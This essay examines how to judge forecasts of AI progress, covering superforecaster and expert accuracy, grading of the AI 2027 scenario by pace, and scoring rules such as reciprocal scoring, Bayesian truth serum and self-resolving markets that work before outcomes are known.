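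The experts' lead on AI did not hold across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The questions on climate technology help to explain this. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, as they had on AI, but here it made their forecasts less accurate. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected cheaper green hydrogen than superforecasters did, and the actual price was higher than either group's median forecast.

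Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that they beat the extrapolation.

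The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. Accurate participants were about as likely as inaccurate ones to think the risk from AI was high, so accuracy on these questions gives no reason to trust one side more than the other. Nobody can test until much later whether short-run skill improves forecasts for 2100.

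Luck could also have hidden a moderate link between skill and estimates of risk. Suppose lasting skill explains a fifth of the variation in participants' scores on the 38 questions and luck explains the rest. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.4 × √0.2, or about 0.18. The 95% margin around zero for 169 people is about 0.15, so a study of this size would miss such a link about a third of the time. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

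### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel has 60 superforecasters and over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Panellists give probabilities and explain their reasoning, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the collection as monthly. The panel is due to run for three years, so an analyst will be able to check whether panellists whose near-term forecasts fail later revise their distant ones, which a single survey cannot show.

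Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and the other half to disagreement between experts. Near-term outcomes can help us judge between experts who disagree, because some will turn out to have been closer than others. They do less to reduce the uncertainty that nearly every expert shares.

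The Forecasting Research Institute collected its spring 2026 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon from this panel. Since a record can't fall unless METR revises it, the measurement of 3.1 hours on May 8 made the public's median of 3 hours too low before the survey closed. The experts' median of 3.4 hours was 0.13 doublings above the new record, which is less than a month of growth even if horizons double every seven months. The forecasts can't be given final scores until the end of December, but the experts seem to have expected much slower growth than METR was already measuring.

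Indicators of this kind are useful only if everyone reads the question the same way. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers found an error in how it had presented one question. That question was about what other people would later judge to have happened, not what would happen.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

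A detailed scenario contains its own indicators. *AI 2027*, whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, came out in April 2025 with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power over the following years. It has AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, grades it by asking how fast reality is moving through the scenario:

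pace = progress made / progress the scenario predicted by the same date

If the scenario implies four doublings of some quantity and three occur, progress on a log scale is 75% of the predicted pace. Four doublings multiply the quantity by 16 and three multiply it by 8, so on a linear scale 7/15, or 47%, of the predicted increase has happened.

The AI Futures Project's first grading, in early 2026, covered 15 predictions in categories including test scores, coding time horizons, company revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up software research. The group averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on whether it used means or medians, and it chose 65% as its headline figure. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions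 are about computing power, which was mostly on pace but does not measure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it.

The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace. The scenario has coding automated 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025, so at a constant pace, coding would be automated 1.75/pace years after publication.

| Pace | How the 15 predictions were combined | Coding automated |
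|---|---|---|
| 58% | By category, low end | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 |
| 75% | By prediction, mean | End of July 2027 |
| 84% | By prediction, median | End of April 2027 |

The same 15 predictions therefore give dates almost a year apart. The AI Futures Project adjusts these dates because it expects computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly than before. After the adjustment, 65% gives a date around the middle of 2028, so the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists 2028.

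In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The group had also removed old predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, which could have raised the estimate even if progress had not sped up. One of these predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5, a pace of 19%. If five categories had paces of 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, their average would be 64%, and dropping the first would raise it to 75% without any change in actual progress.

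### How far the pace can be trusted

The pace of progress relative to the scenario depends on which curve represents the scenario. On the same measurements, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's originally published curve, which contained an error.

The result also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress if horizons double every four months. On randomly chosen internal work at AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. According to Naam,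 OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied, so a grader who used that series would have found a much slower pace.

Averaging pace ratios can also mislead, because the result depends on which way the ratio is written. If progress is half as fast as in the scenario on one metric and twice as fast on another, the mean pace is 1.25 times the scenario's, so reality seems ahead. If the grader instead measures how many real years each scenario year takes, the values are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so reality seems behind. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is 1 in both cases.

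A saturated test limits the pace it can show. If a scenario predicts a rise from 90% to 99%, the highest possible pace is 1.11, which requires a perfect score. If faulty problems lower the real ceiling to 94%, the pace cannot exceed 0.44, however capable AI systems become.

Measured progress depends on the starting value as much as on the outcome. After *AI 2027* was published, a METR trial found that developers had worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about equal to its original estimate for early 2025. Comparing those two estimates shows hardly any progress, although the AI Futures Project believes the speed-up grew significantly during the year.

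Early gradings are also fragile because extrapolation magnifies small differences. In autumn 2025, about six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged reality to be roughly one month behind it, a pace of about 83%. At a pace of 65%, reality would have been two months behind. The one-month difference between those two paces grows to seven months when extrapolated to the automation of coding.

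The assumption that the pace stays constant is probably the weakest part of the method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, progress by August 2026 would have covered 12 of the scenario's 21 months before automated coding. The remaining nine would take another year at that pace, six months if the pace doubled, and two years if it halved.

A large change of this kind may already be under way. In its November 2026 report, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an AI-driven acceleration of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the same group had estimated overall progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. The two findings are compatible, because the earlier one is about how far AI has come and the later one is about how much AI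 is now speeding up research, but a constant pace cannot represent both. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

That is a large revision to base on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important data. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

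*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises the problem of Ana's ratio. Faster research at Anthropic is evidence about whether AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at almost everything, because that step may need data from outside AI research. If they are right, METR's result was about equally likely whether or not superintelligence is near, so it should hardly change their superintelligence forecasts. This seems the right way to use METR's report, and it allows the same evidence to count heavily for one distant claim and barely for another.

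### Accuracy at longer horizons

The available data don't show forecasts losing accuracy at a steady rate that an analyst could use to discount a good short-term record. PredictionBook, a public website where users record forecasts and judge the outcomes themselves, has one of the few large collections that extend beyond five years. The table includes the Brier score users would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

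| Time ahead | Forecasts | Actual Brier score | Expected if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Scores improve with forecast range, though the far future is hardly easier to predict. The long-range questions were different from the short-range ones, and users gave them more extreme probabilities, mostly that something would not happen. The last column barely changes, so most of the improvement reflects easier questions. A fair test would compare forecasts of the same question made at different times.

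PredictionBook users also overestimated how often events would happen, and by more at longer horizons. Forecasts of AI test results have recently erred in the other direction, as in the 2022 tournament, so adjusting them for the bias found in general forecasts would have made them worse.

For AI in particular, Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, analysed 69 resolved questions out of 111 it had commissioned from Metaculus. It found no change in accuracy with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. The analysis compared horizons of under one year with horizons of about two years, and most of the questions came due before or very soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the finding is now mainly historical. It is also imprecise, as the 95% interval for the change in log score runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If that unit is a day, the interval allows a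 change of 0.7 in a year, as large as the average score of 0.70.

The same analysis shows how pooling questions can hide errors. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so the forecasts had no detectable bias overall. Someone who used the whole record to judge a forecast of AI capabilities would have missed the bias on AI tests, the questions most relevant to that forecast.

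In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but both of these change slowly and rarely, which makes them a poor comparison for AI.

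### Choosing indicators with a conditional tree

Since only a few indicators will resolve in time, it is worth choosing ones that could change the distant forecast. An indicator's value can be measured by how far it is expected to move that forecast. Ana's test score has a 60% chance of raising her 40% to 50% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 25%. The expected squared change is

0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015

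She can also expect the indicator to improve her Brier score on the 2040 question by this amount, from 0.24 to 0.225.

The forecaster thinks another indicator has a 95% chance of success if the milestone will arrive by 2040 and a 90% chance if it won't. Failure would also lower her forecast from 40% to 25%, but she thinks failure has only an 8% chance, and success would raise the forecast by just 1.3 percentage points. The expected squared change in her forecast is 0.002, so the test score is worth nearly eight times as much as this indicator.

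A conditional tree extends this over several dates. Each answer leads to a new question, which can differ between branches because the most informative question in 2030 may depend on what happened in 2028. Suppose Ana adds one question for each branch:

| Test score passes 80% by 2028 | Next indicator, by 2030 | Chance of this path | Ana's forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Happens | 36% | 67% |
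| Yes | Does not happen | 24% | 25% |
| No | Happens | 12% | 50% |
| No | Does not happen | 28% | 14% |

The forecasts average 40% when weighted by the probability of each path, as they must if Ana's beliefs are consistent. The expected squared change is now 0.051, more than three times the figure for the first question alone. An analyst can score her probabilities for 2028 and 2030 when those outcomes are known, and later check whether she changes her 2040 forecast as she said she would.

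When people disagree, they can look for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs most in expectation.

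The gap between the two groups limits what any such question can do. Suppose both groups agree that some outcome is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If that outcome occurred, the first group would move from 20% to 71% and the second from 0.12% to 1.2%. For the second group to reach 20%, the outcome would have to be about 200 times as likely, rather than ten.

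## Scoring forecasts that no outcome can yet settle

Someone who wants a careful forecast about 2040 has to reward it long before then, because a promise to pay once the outcome is known is a weak motive over such a long period, and for some questions no motive at all. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks for the probability of its own bankruptcy. If the firm pays for accuracy afterwards, forecasters do best by answering zero, because they are paid only if the firm survives. A prize for forecasting an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

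Several proposed methods score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Some compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, and others compare it with the forecaster's own answers to related questions or to the same question at different times.

### Predicting another panel

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. If Ana names 2045 and the other group's median is 2041, her penalty is the squared gap, 16, no matter when the milestone arrives.

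Forecasters should benefit from honesty because each group expects the other to be looking for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on when they cannot confer. But other answers can also be Schelling points. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The first two stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and expects others who do it to reach the same answer.

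Ana also has a reason to report honestly only if she expects the other group to agree with her. In the formal model, a forecaster who has only her own estimate expects the others' average to be about the same, so she reports it. But AI forecasters can read published surveys. Suppose Ana's own estimate is 2035 and she knows that panels like this one usually say 2045. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 2045. If she cares equally about the prize and being right, she should report 2040.

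Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article that nobody else will find scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole team has a 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, chance of missing it. But if the information is an AI company's unpublished result and each person has only a 1% chance of learning it, the team's chance of missing it is about 60%.

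### How well reciprocal scoring has worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online for quantile forecasts of ten quantities at the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, which the researchers described to them as a Brier score. Another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter.

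Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Typical error of the median forecast | Typical error of all five quantiles | Typical time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
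| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than no incentive (p = 0.001). On all five quantiles it did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03), but that comparison is doubtful because the error measure favours narrow ranges. The researchers used the squared distance of each quantile from the outcome, and a forecaster minimizes this in expectation by giving her mean for all five quantiles. The group scored on outcomes typically gave a narrower range than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and an equally wide one on the other two, which may explain the difference.

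The experiment better supports paying amateurs to predict experts' answers than having two panels predict each other's. Lehmann points out that the participants could treat the superforecasters' answers as close to the truth, which would be harder with a group no more skilled than themselves. The questions also resolved within four weeks, and most had recent data that anyone could look up.

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues tried the two-panel version. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how far each of 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody could observe those effects, but the year's death toll became known. The forecasters' combined median was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. That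 error of 99,000 is more than twice the effect they expected from the best package of policies, a little over 40,000 lives.

Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. They found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy, though the version in the tournament was stricter than most American orders. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%.

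The 2022 tournament on existential risk also paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But accuracy on the near-term questions was almost unrelated to estimates of risk, so skill at predicting colleagues was a poor guide to what accurate forecasters thought and gives little reason to believe the lower estimates. The best predictors may have given lower estimates because superforecasters, whose median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was 9% against the experts' 20%, had more practice at guessing how other forecasters think.

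### Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding people for agreeing can lead them to withhold what they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label a picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, instead pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts the share of respondents who will choose each one. Write xₖ for the actual share who choose answer k, gₖ for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ for the respondent's own prediction. Someone who chooses answer k scores

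ln(xₖ/gₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ)

where α is a positive weight and higher scores are better. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second adds up over all the answers and penalizes bad predictions of the shares. It is zero if the respondent's predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people say whether AI will automate most scientific research by 2040. Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 45% will say yes. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.45^0.4 × 0.20^0.6, or 0.277. For no it is 0.689. With α at 1, the scores are:

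| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.277 | +0.37 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.689 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Yes" gets the better score even though most people said "no". Honest answers should score best because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who believe "yes" expect 45% of people to give that answer, while the rest expect only 20% to do so. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects it to be more common than the average prediction, so saying "yes" is her best choice if others are honest.

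The proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they begin with the same prior beliefs, and that those who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else. These are demanding assumptions for AI researchers, some of whom have argued for years from different starting points. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so an organiser who wants dates has to offer ranges of years as the options. A high score does not make an answer true, because "yes" might be surprisingly common when a fashionable argument has spread faster than people realised.

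In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most money but did not explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". The assurance makes people more honest. In one experiment, people who were asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%. Others who were assured that honesty paid said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. There is less evidence on the formula itself. In an experiment without the assurance, participants who saw their scores after each question gradually stopped claiming to recognise invented names.

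Forecasting also takes knowledge and effort, and ensuring that forecasters are honest provides neither. When researchers used the method for American football games, respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

Respondents can also earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers as by being honest. Gao and colleagues observed this in 2014 with a related scheme that paid for matching reports. Over repeated rounds, players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. People paid a fixed fee were more truthful, but honesty took no effort in that game, which favoured the fixed fee. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them.

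One variant, choice-matching, uses a near-term indicator. In Lehmann's illustration, respondents estimate how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and forecast whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. After 2030, each person's payment depends partly on her own score for the milestone and partly on the average score of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic expects other sceptics to forecast the milestone better, so she should give the sceptical answer about 2100 to be grouped with them. The method fails if people who disagree about 2100 agree about 2030. This can easily happen with AI, where researchers with very different timelines may expect similar test scores.

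### Surrogate scoring rules

Sometimes an organiser has an unreliable ruling on the outcome. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct a score for the errors in such a ruling. Let e₁ be the chance that the ruling is no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it is yes when the truth is no. If S₁ and S₀ are a forecast's Brier scores for yes and no, a corrected score is

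[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₁ − e₀) if the ruling is yes

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₁ − e₀) if the ruling is no

With e₁ at 0.2 and e₀ at 0.1, a forecast of 70% has a true Brier score of 0.09 if the truth is yes and 0.49 if it is no. The corrected score is −0.024 after a ruling of yes and 0.547 after a ruling of no. If the truth is yes, the ruling is right 80% of the time, so the expected corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547, or 0.09. If the truth is no, the same calculation gives 0.49. A single corrected score can be negative, but the expected corrected score equals the true score.

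This would suit milestones on which an AI judge has ruled, if someone has measured how often the judge mistakes yes for no and no for yes. A milestone in 2040 has no ruling yet, so Liu and Chen's truth serum uses another forecaster's answer instead, and estimates the error rates from how forecasters' answers match across many questions. It assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the true answer, and that each person's error rates are the same on every question. The organiser must also know whether yes or no is the more common answer overall.

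Liu and Chen report that surrogate scores ranked people much as true scores did on seven sets of human judgments, and came close to participants' actual Brier scores in a forecasting contest. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores to reward people who judged whether scientific claims were reliable. The researchers cautioned that they could say little about whether they had found the best experts, because they had no verified answers for comparison.

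The independence assumption matters most. If two forecasters are each wrong on 30% of questions, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42%. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and a method that estimates error rates from agreement would produce estimates near zero.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

An ordinary prediction market pays traders when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each one, the market closes with a small fixed chance. If p is the forecast before Ana's, q is hers and r is the last one, she receives

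r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

in whatever unit the organiser chooses. Suppose she moves the forecast from 30% to 50%. If the market closes at 60%, she gains 0.17, and if it closes at 20%, she loses 0.17.

The last forecaster is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecast. But someone who forecasts just before her could push her towards a more extreme answer and profit. The organiser therefore pays the final few forecasters a flat fee and scores only those far enough from the end to have little influence on the last forecast. If everybody repeats the same number, q always equals p and all the scored payments are zero, so this collusion earns less than honest forecasting.

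Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters share a prior, their pieces of information are independent given the outcome, and each person adds at least some minimum amount of information. AI forecasters who have read the same papers do not fit these conditions well. The fiftieth forecaster may know little more than the fifth, in which case the fifth can still influence the price that determines her payment. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments with the market to future work.

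### Bets that lose in every case

An analyst can also check a forecaster's answers against each other, without a panel. A milestone that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2040, so its probability by 2030 cannot be higher than its probability by 2040. If Ana gives 40% for 2030 and 30% for 2040, her forecasts are inconsistent.

To quantify this, suppose there are tickets that pay $1 if the milestone arrives by a given year. Ana's forecasts imply that she would buy a 2030 ticket for 40 cents and sell a 2040 ticket for 30 cents. If she does both, she starts with a 10-cent loss. If the milestone arrives by 2030, she collects a dollar on the ticket she bought and owes a dollar on the one she sold. If it arrives between 2031 and 2040, she owes the dollar and collects nothing.

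| When the milestone arrives | Ana's loss on the two tickets | Brier total for 40% and 30% | Brier total for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | $0.10 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| 2031 to 2040 | $1.10 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| After 2040 or never | $0.10 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

Ana's guaranteed loss of 10 cents per pair of tickets measures the size of the violation. The violation also makes her forecasts less accurate. As the last two columns show, changing both forecasts to 35% would improve her Brier total by at least 0.005, whatever happened.

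The same check applies to linked questions. Ana's conditional forecasts about the test score, in the previous section, imply a 40% chance of the milestone by 2040. If she separately states 30%, someone can combine bets on the score, on the milestone, and on the milestone given each score result so that she loses 10 cents whatever happens. An organiser could apply such checks to AI surveys, where question wording can move the answers by decades.

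Repairing an incoherent forecast guarantees only a small gain. Ana's 10-point violation adds at least 0.005 to her total Brier score, whereas a coherent forecast of 10% on both dates scores 1.62 if the milestone arrives by 2030. Coherence is therefore useful mainly if it indicates care or knowledge, and some tests suggest that it does. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people extra related questions, adjusted their answers to be coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. They reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI models whose answers left less room for guaranteed profits also tended to have better Brier scores.

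Both results concern questions that researchers could already score. Stronger models are probably better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation between the two need not hold among experts who all avoid contradictions. Coherence is also easy to fake, since anyone can draw a smooth curve and read all the answers from it.

Coherence checks also don't penalize gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster who thinks an election is a coin toss but commits to one winner and makes every other forecast fit. Similarly, suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI boom, and ten milestones will all arrive if it happens and none otherwise. Forecasting 100% on all ten is coherent and gives the forecaster a 50% chance of winning the contest, even though the expected Brier score is 0.5, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50%.

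### Testing revisions

A forecaster who changes her mind leaves a record that an analyst can test before the outcome is known. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how far a probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who makes rational use of new information, the two are equal on average:

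expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

A rational forecaster cannot expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her present one. If she expected it to be higher, she should already have raised it. So if p is today's probability and p′ is tomorrow's, the average of p′ is p, and the expected squared change is the average of p′² minus p². If uncertainty is measured as p − p², its expected fall is (p − p²) minus the average of (p′ − p′²), which also equals the average of p′² minus p². Adding up the days shows that, over any period, the expected sum of squared daily changes equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

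For Ana's test score, which would move her forecast from 40% to either 50% or 25%, both sides equal 0.015.

Now suppose that a forecaster's probability for a milestone by 2035 goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3, then to 0.6.

| Revision | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.2 | – | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

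The forecaster changed her mind a great deal (movement is 0.22) and ended up less certain (uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.24). The reduction in uncertainty is therefore −0.08, and the excess movement is 0.22 − (−0.08) = 0.30.

One such path proves nothing, because the news may have pointed in different directions. Over many questions, though, a rational forecaster's excess should average about zero. A positive average suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news, and a negative one suggests that she reacts too slowly. For example, if she raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, movement is only 0.04 while uncertainty falls by 0.16, and a reader who noticed the habit could have predicted her next step.

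The analyst can divide the average excess by its standard error across questions, as with differences in Brier scores. Shared causes are a concern here too, because one surprising model release may move a forecaster's probabilities on 30 milestones at once.

Surveys need another correction if the organiser draws a new sample of experts each time, because the average probability then moves even when nobody changes their mind. With a standard error of 5 percentage points in each survey, every revision adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected excess, so ten revisions add 0.05. A scorer can use the sampling margin to calculate how much movement to subtract.

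The test works for a probability by a fixed date but not for a median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. At the end of 2026, her median is 2033. A year later, there is a 90% chance that the milestone has not arrived and her median is 2034, and a 10% chance that it arrived in 2027, six years before her earlier median. She therefore expects her median to move 0.3 years later on average. Her median can become a year later every year even though her reasoning is consistent.

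Her probability for 2033, by contrast, starts at 52% and falls to 34% by the end of 2029 if the milestone has not arrived, but the possibility of a jump to 100% balances these small declines. So the shift in Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027 does not show whether he overreacted. A series of his probabilities for one fixed date could show this when combined with similar series on other questions.

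### When the whole panel is wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that forecasts can agree and be coherent without being accurate. In reciprocal scoring, for example, suppose one group's median is too high by b + u and the other's by b + v, where b is the error they share. The gap between the medians is u − v, so no score based on the gap can detect the shared error, however large it is.

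Panels of skilled forecasters share errors. The Covid forecasters underestimated deaths by 99,000, and superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI results that followed within three years. Two panels of those superforecasters would still have earned excellent reciprocal scores on the same questions. Dissenters such as Ana, who might have corrected the panel, would have lost money by reporting what they believed. Coherence checks and revision tests do not discourage dissent this way, but a forecaster can pass both while being wrong about everything, as long as her forecasts are consistent with each other and she revises them at the right rate.

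Karger and colleagues reply that the usual alternative is to ask for opinions without offering a reward. Their control group was asked in this way and was less accurate. They also recommend choosing forecasters with good records and checking the results against later evidence. Where experts belong to rival schools, an organiser can ask forecasters to predict each school's answer separately, as researchers have proposed for four schools of thought about China. Writing in 2022 about existential risk, Karger and colleagues present predictions of other forecasters' judgments as a supplement to scoring on outcomes. They argue that even modest gains in information would be worthwhile when so many lives are at stake.

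This is a good reason to use reciprocal scoring to get people to work on a question, but a much weaker reason to use the scores to decide whom to believe about 2040, because a panel of forecasters with good records on elections or oil prices may still share a mistake about AI.

An organiser can reduce the risk by including AI questions that will resolve within a year or two and checking whether the panel's median is biased on those. She can also keep part of the prize money for the eventual outcome. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will apply it. Ana would have at least one reason to report 2035 when everybody else says 2045.
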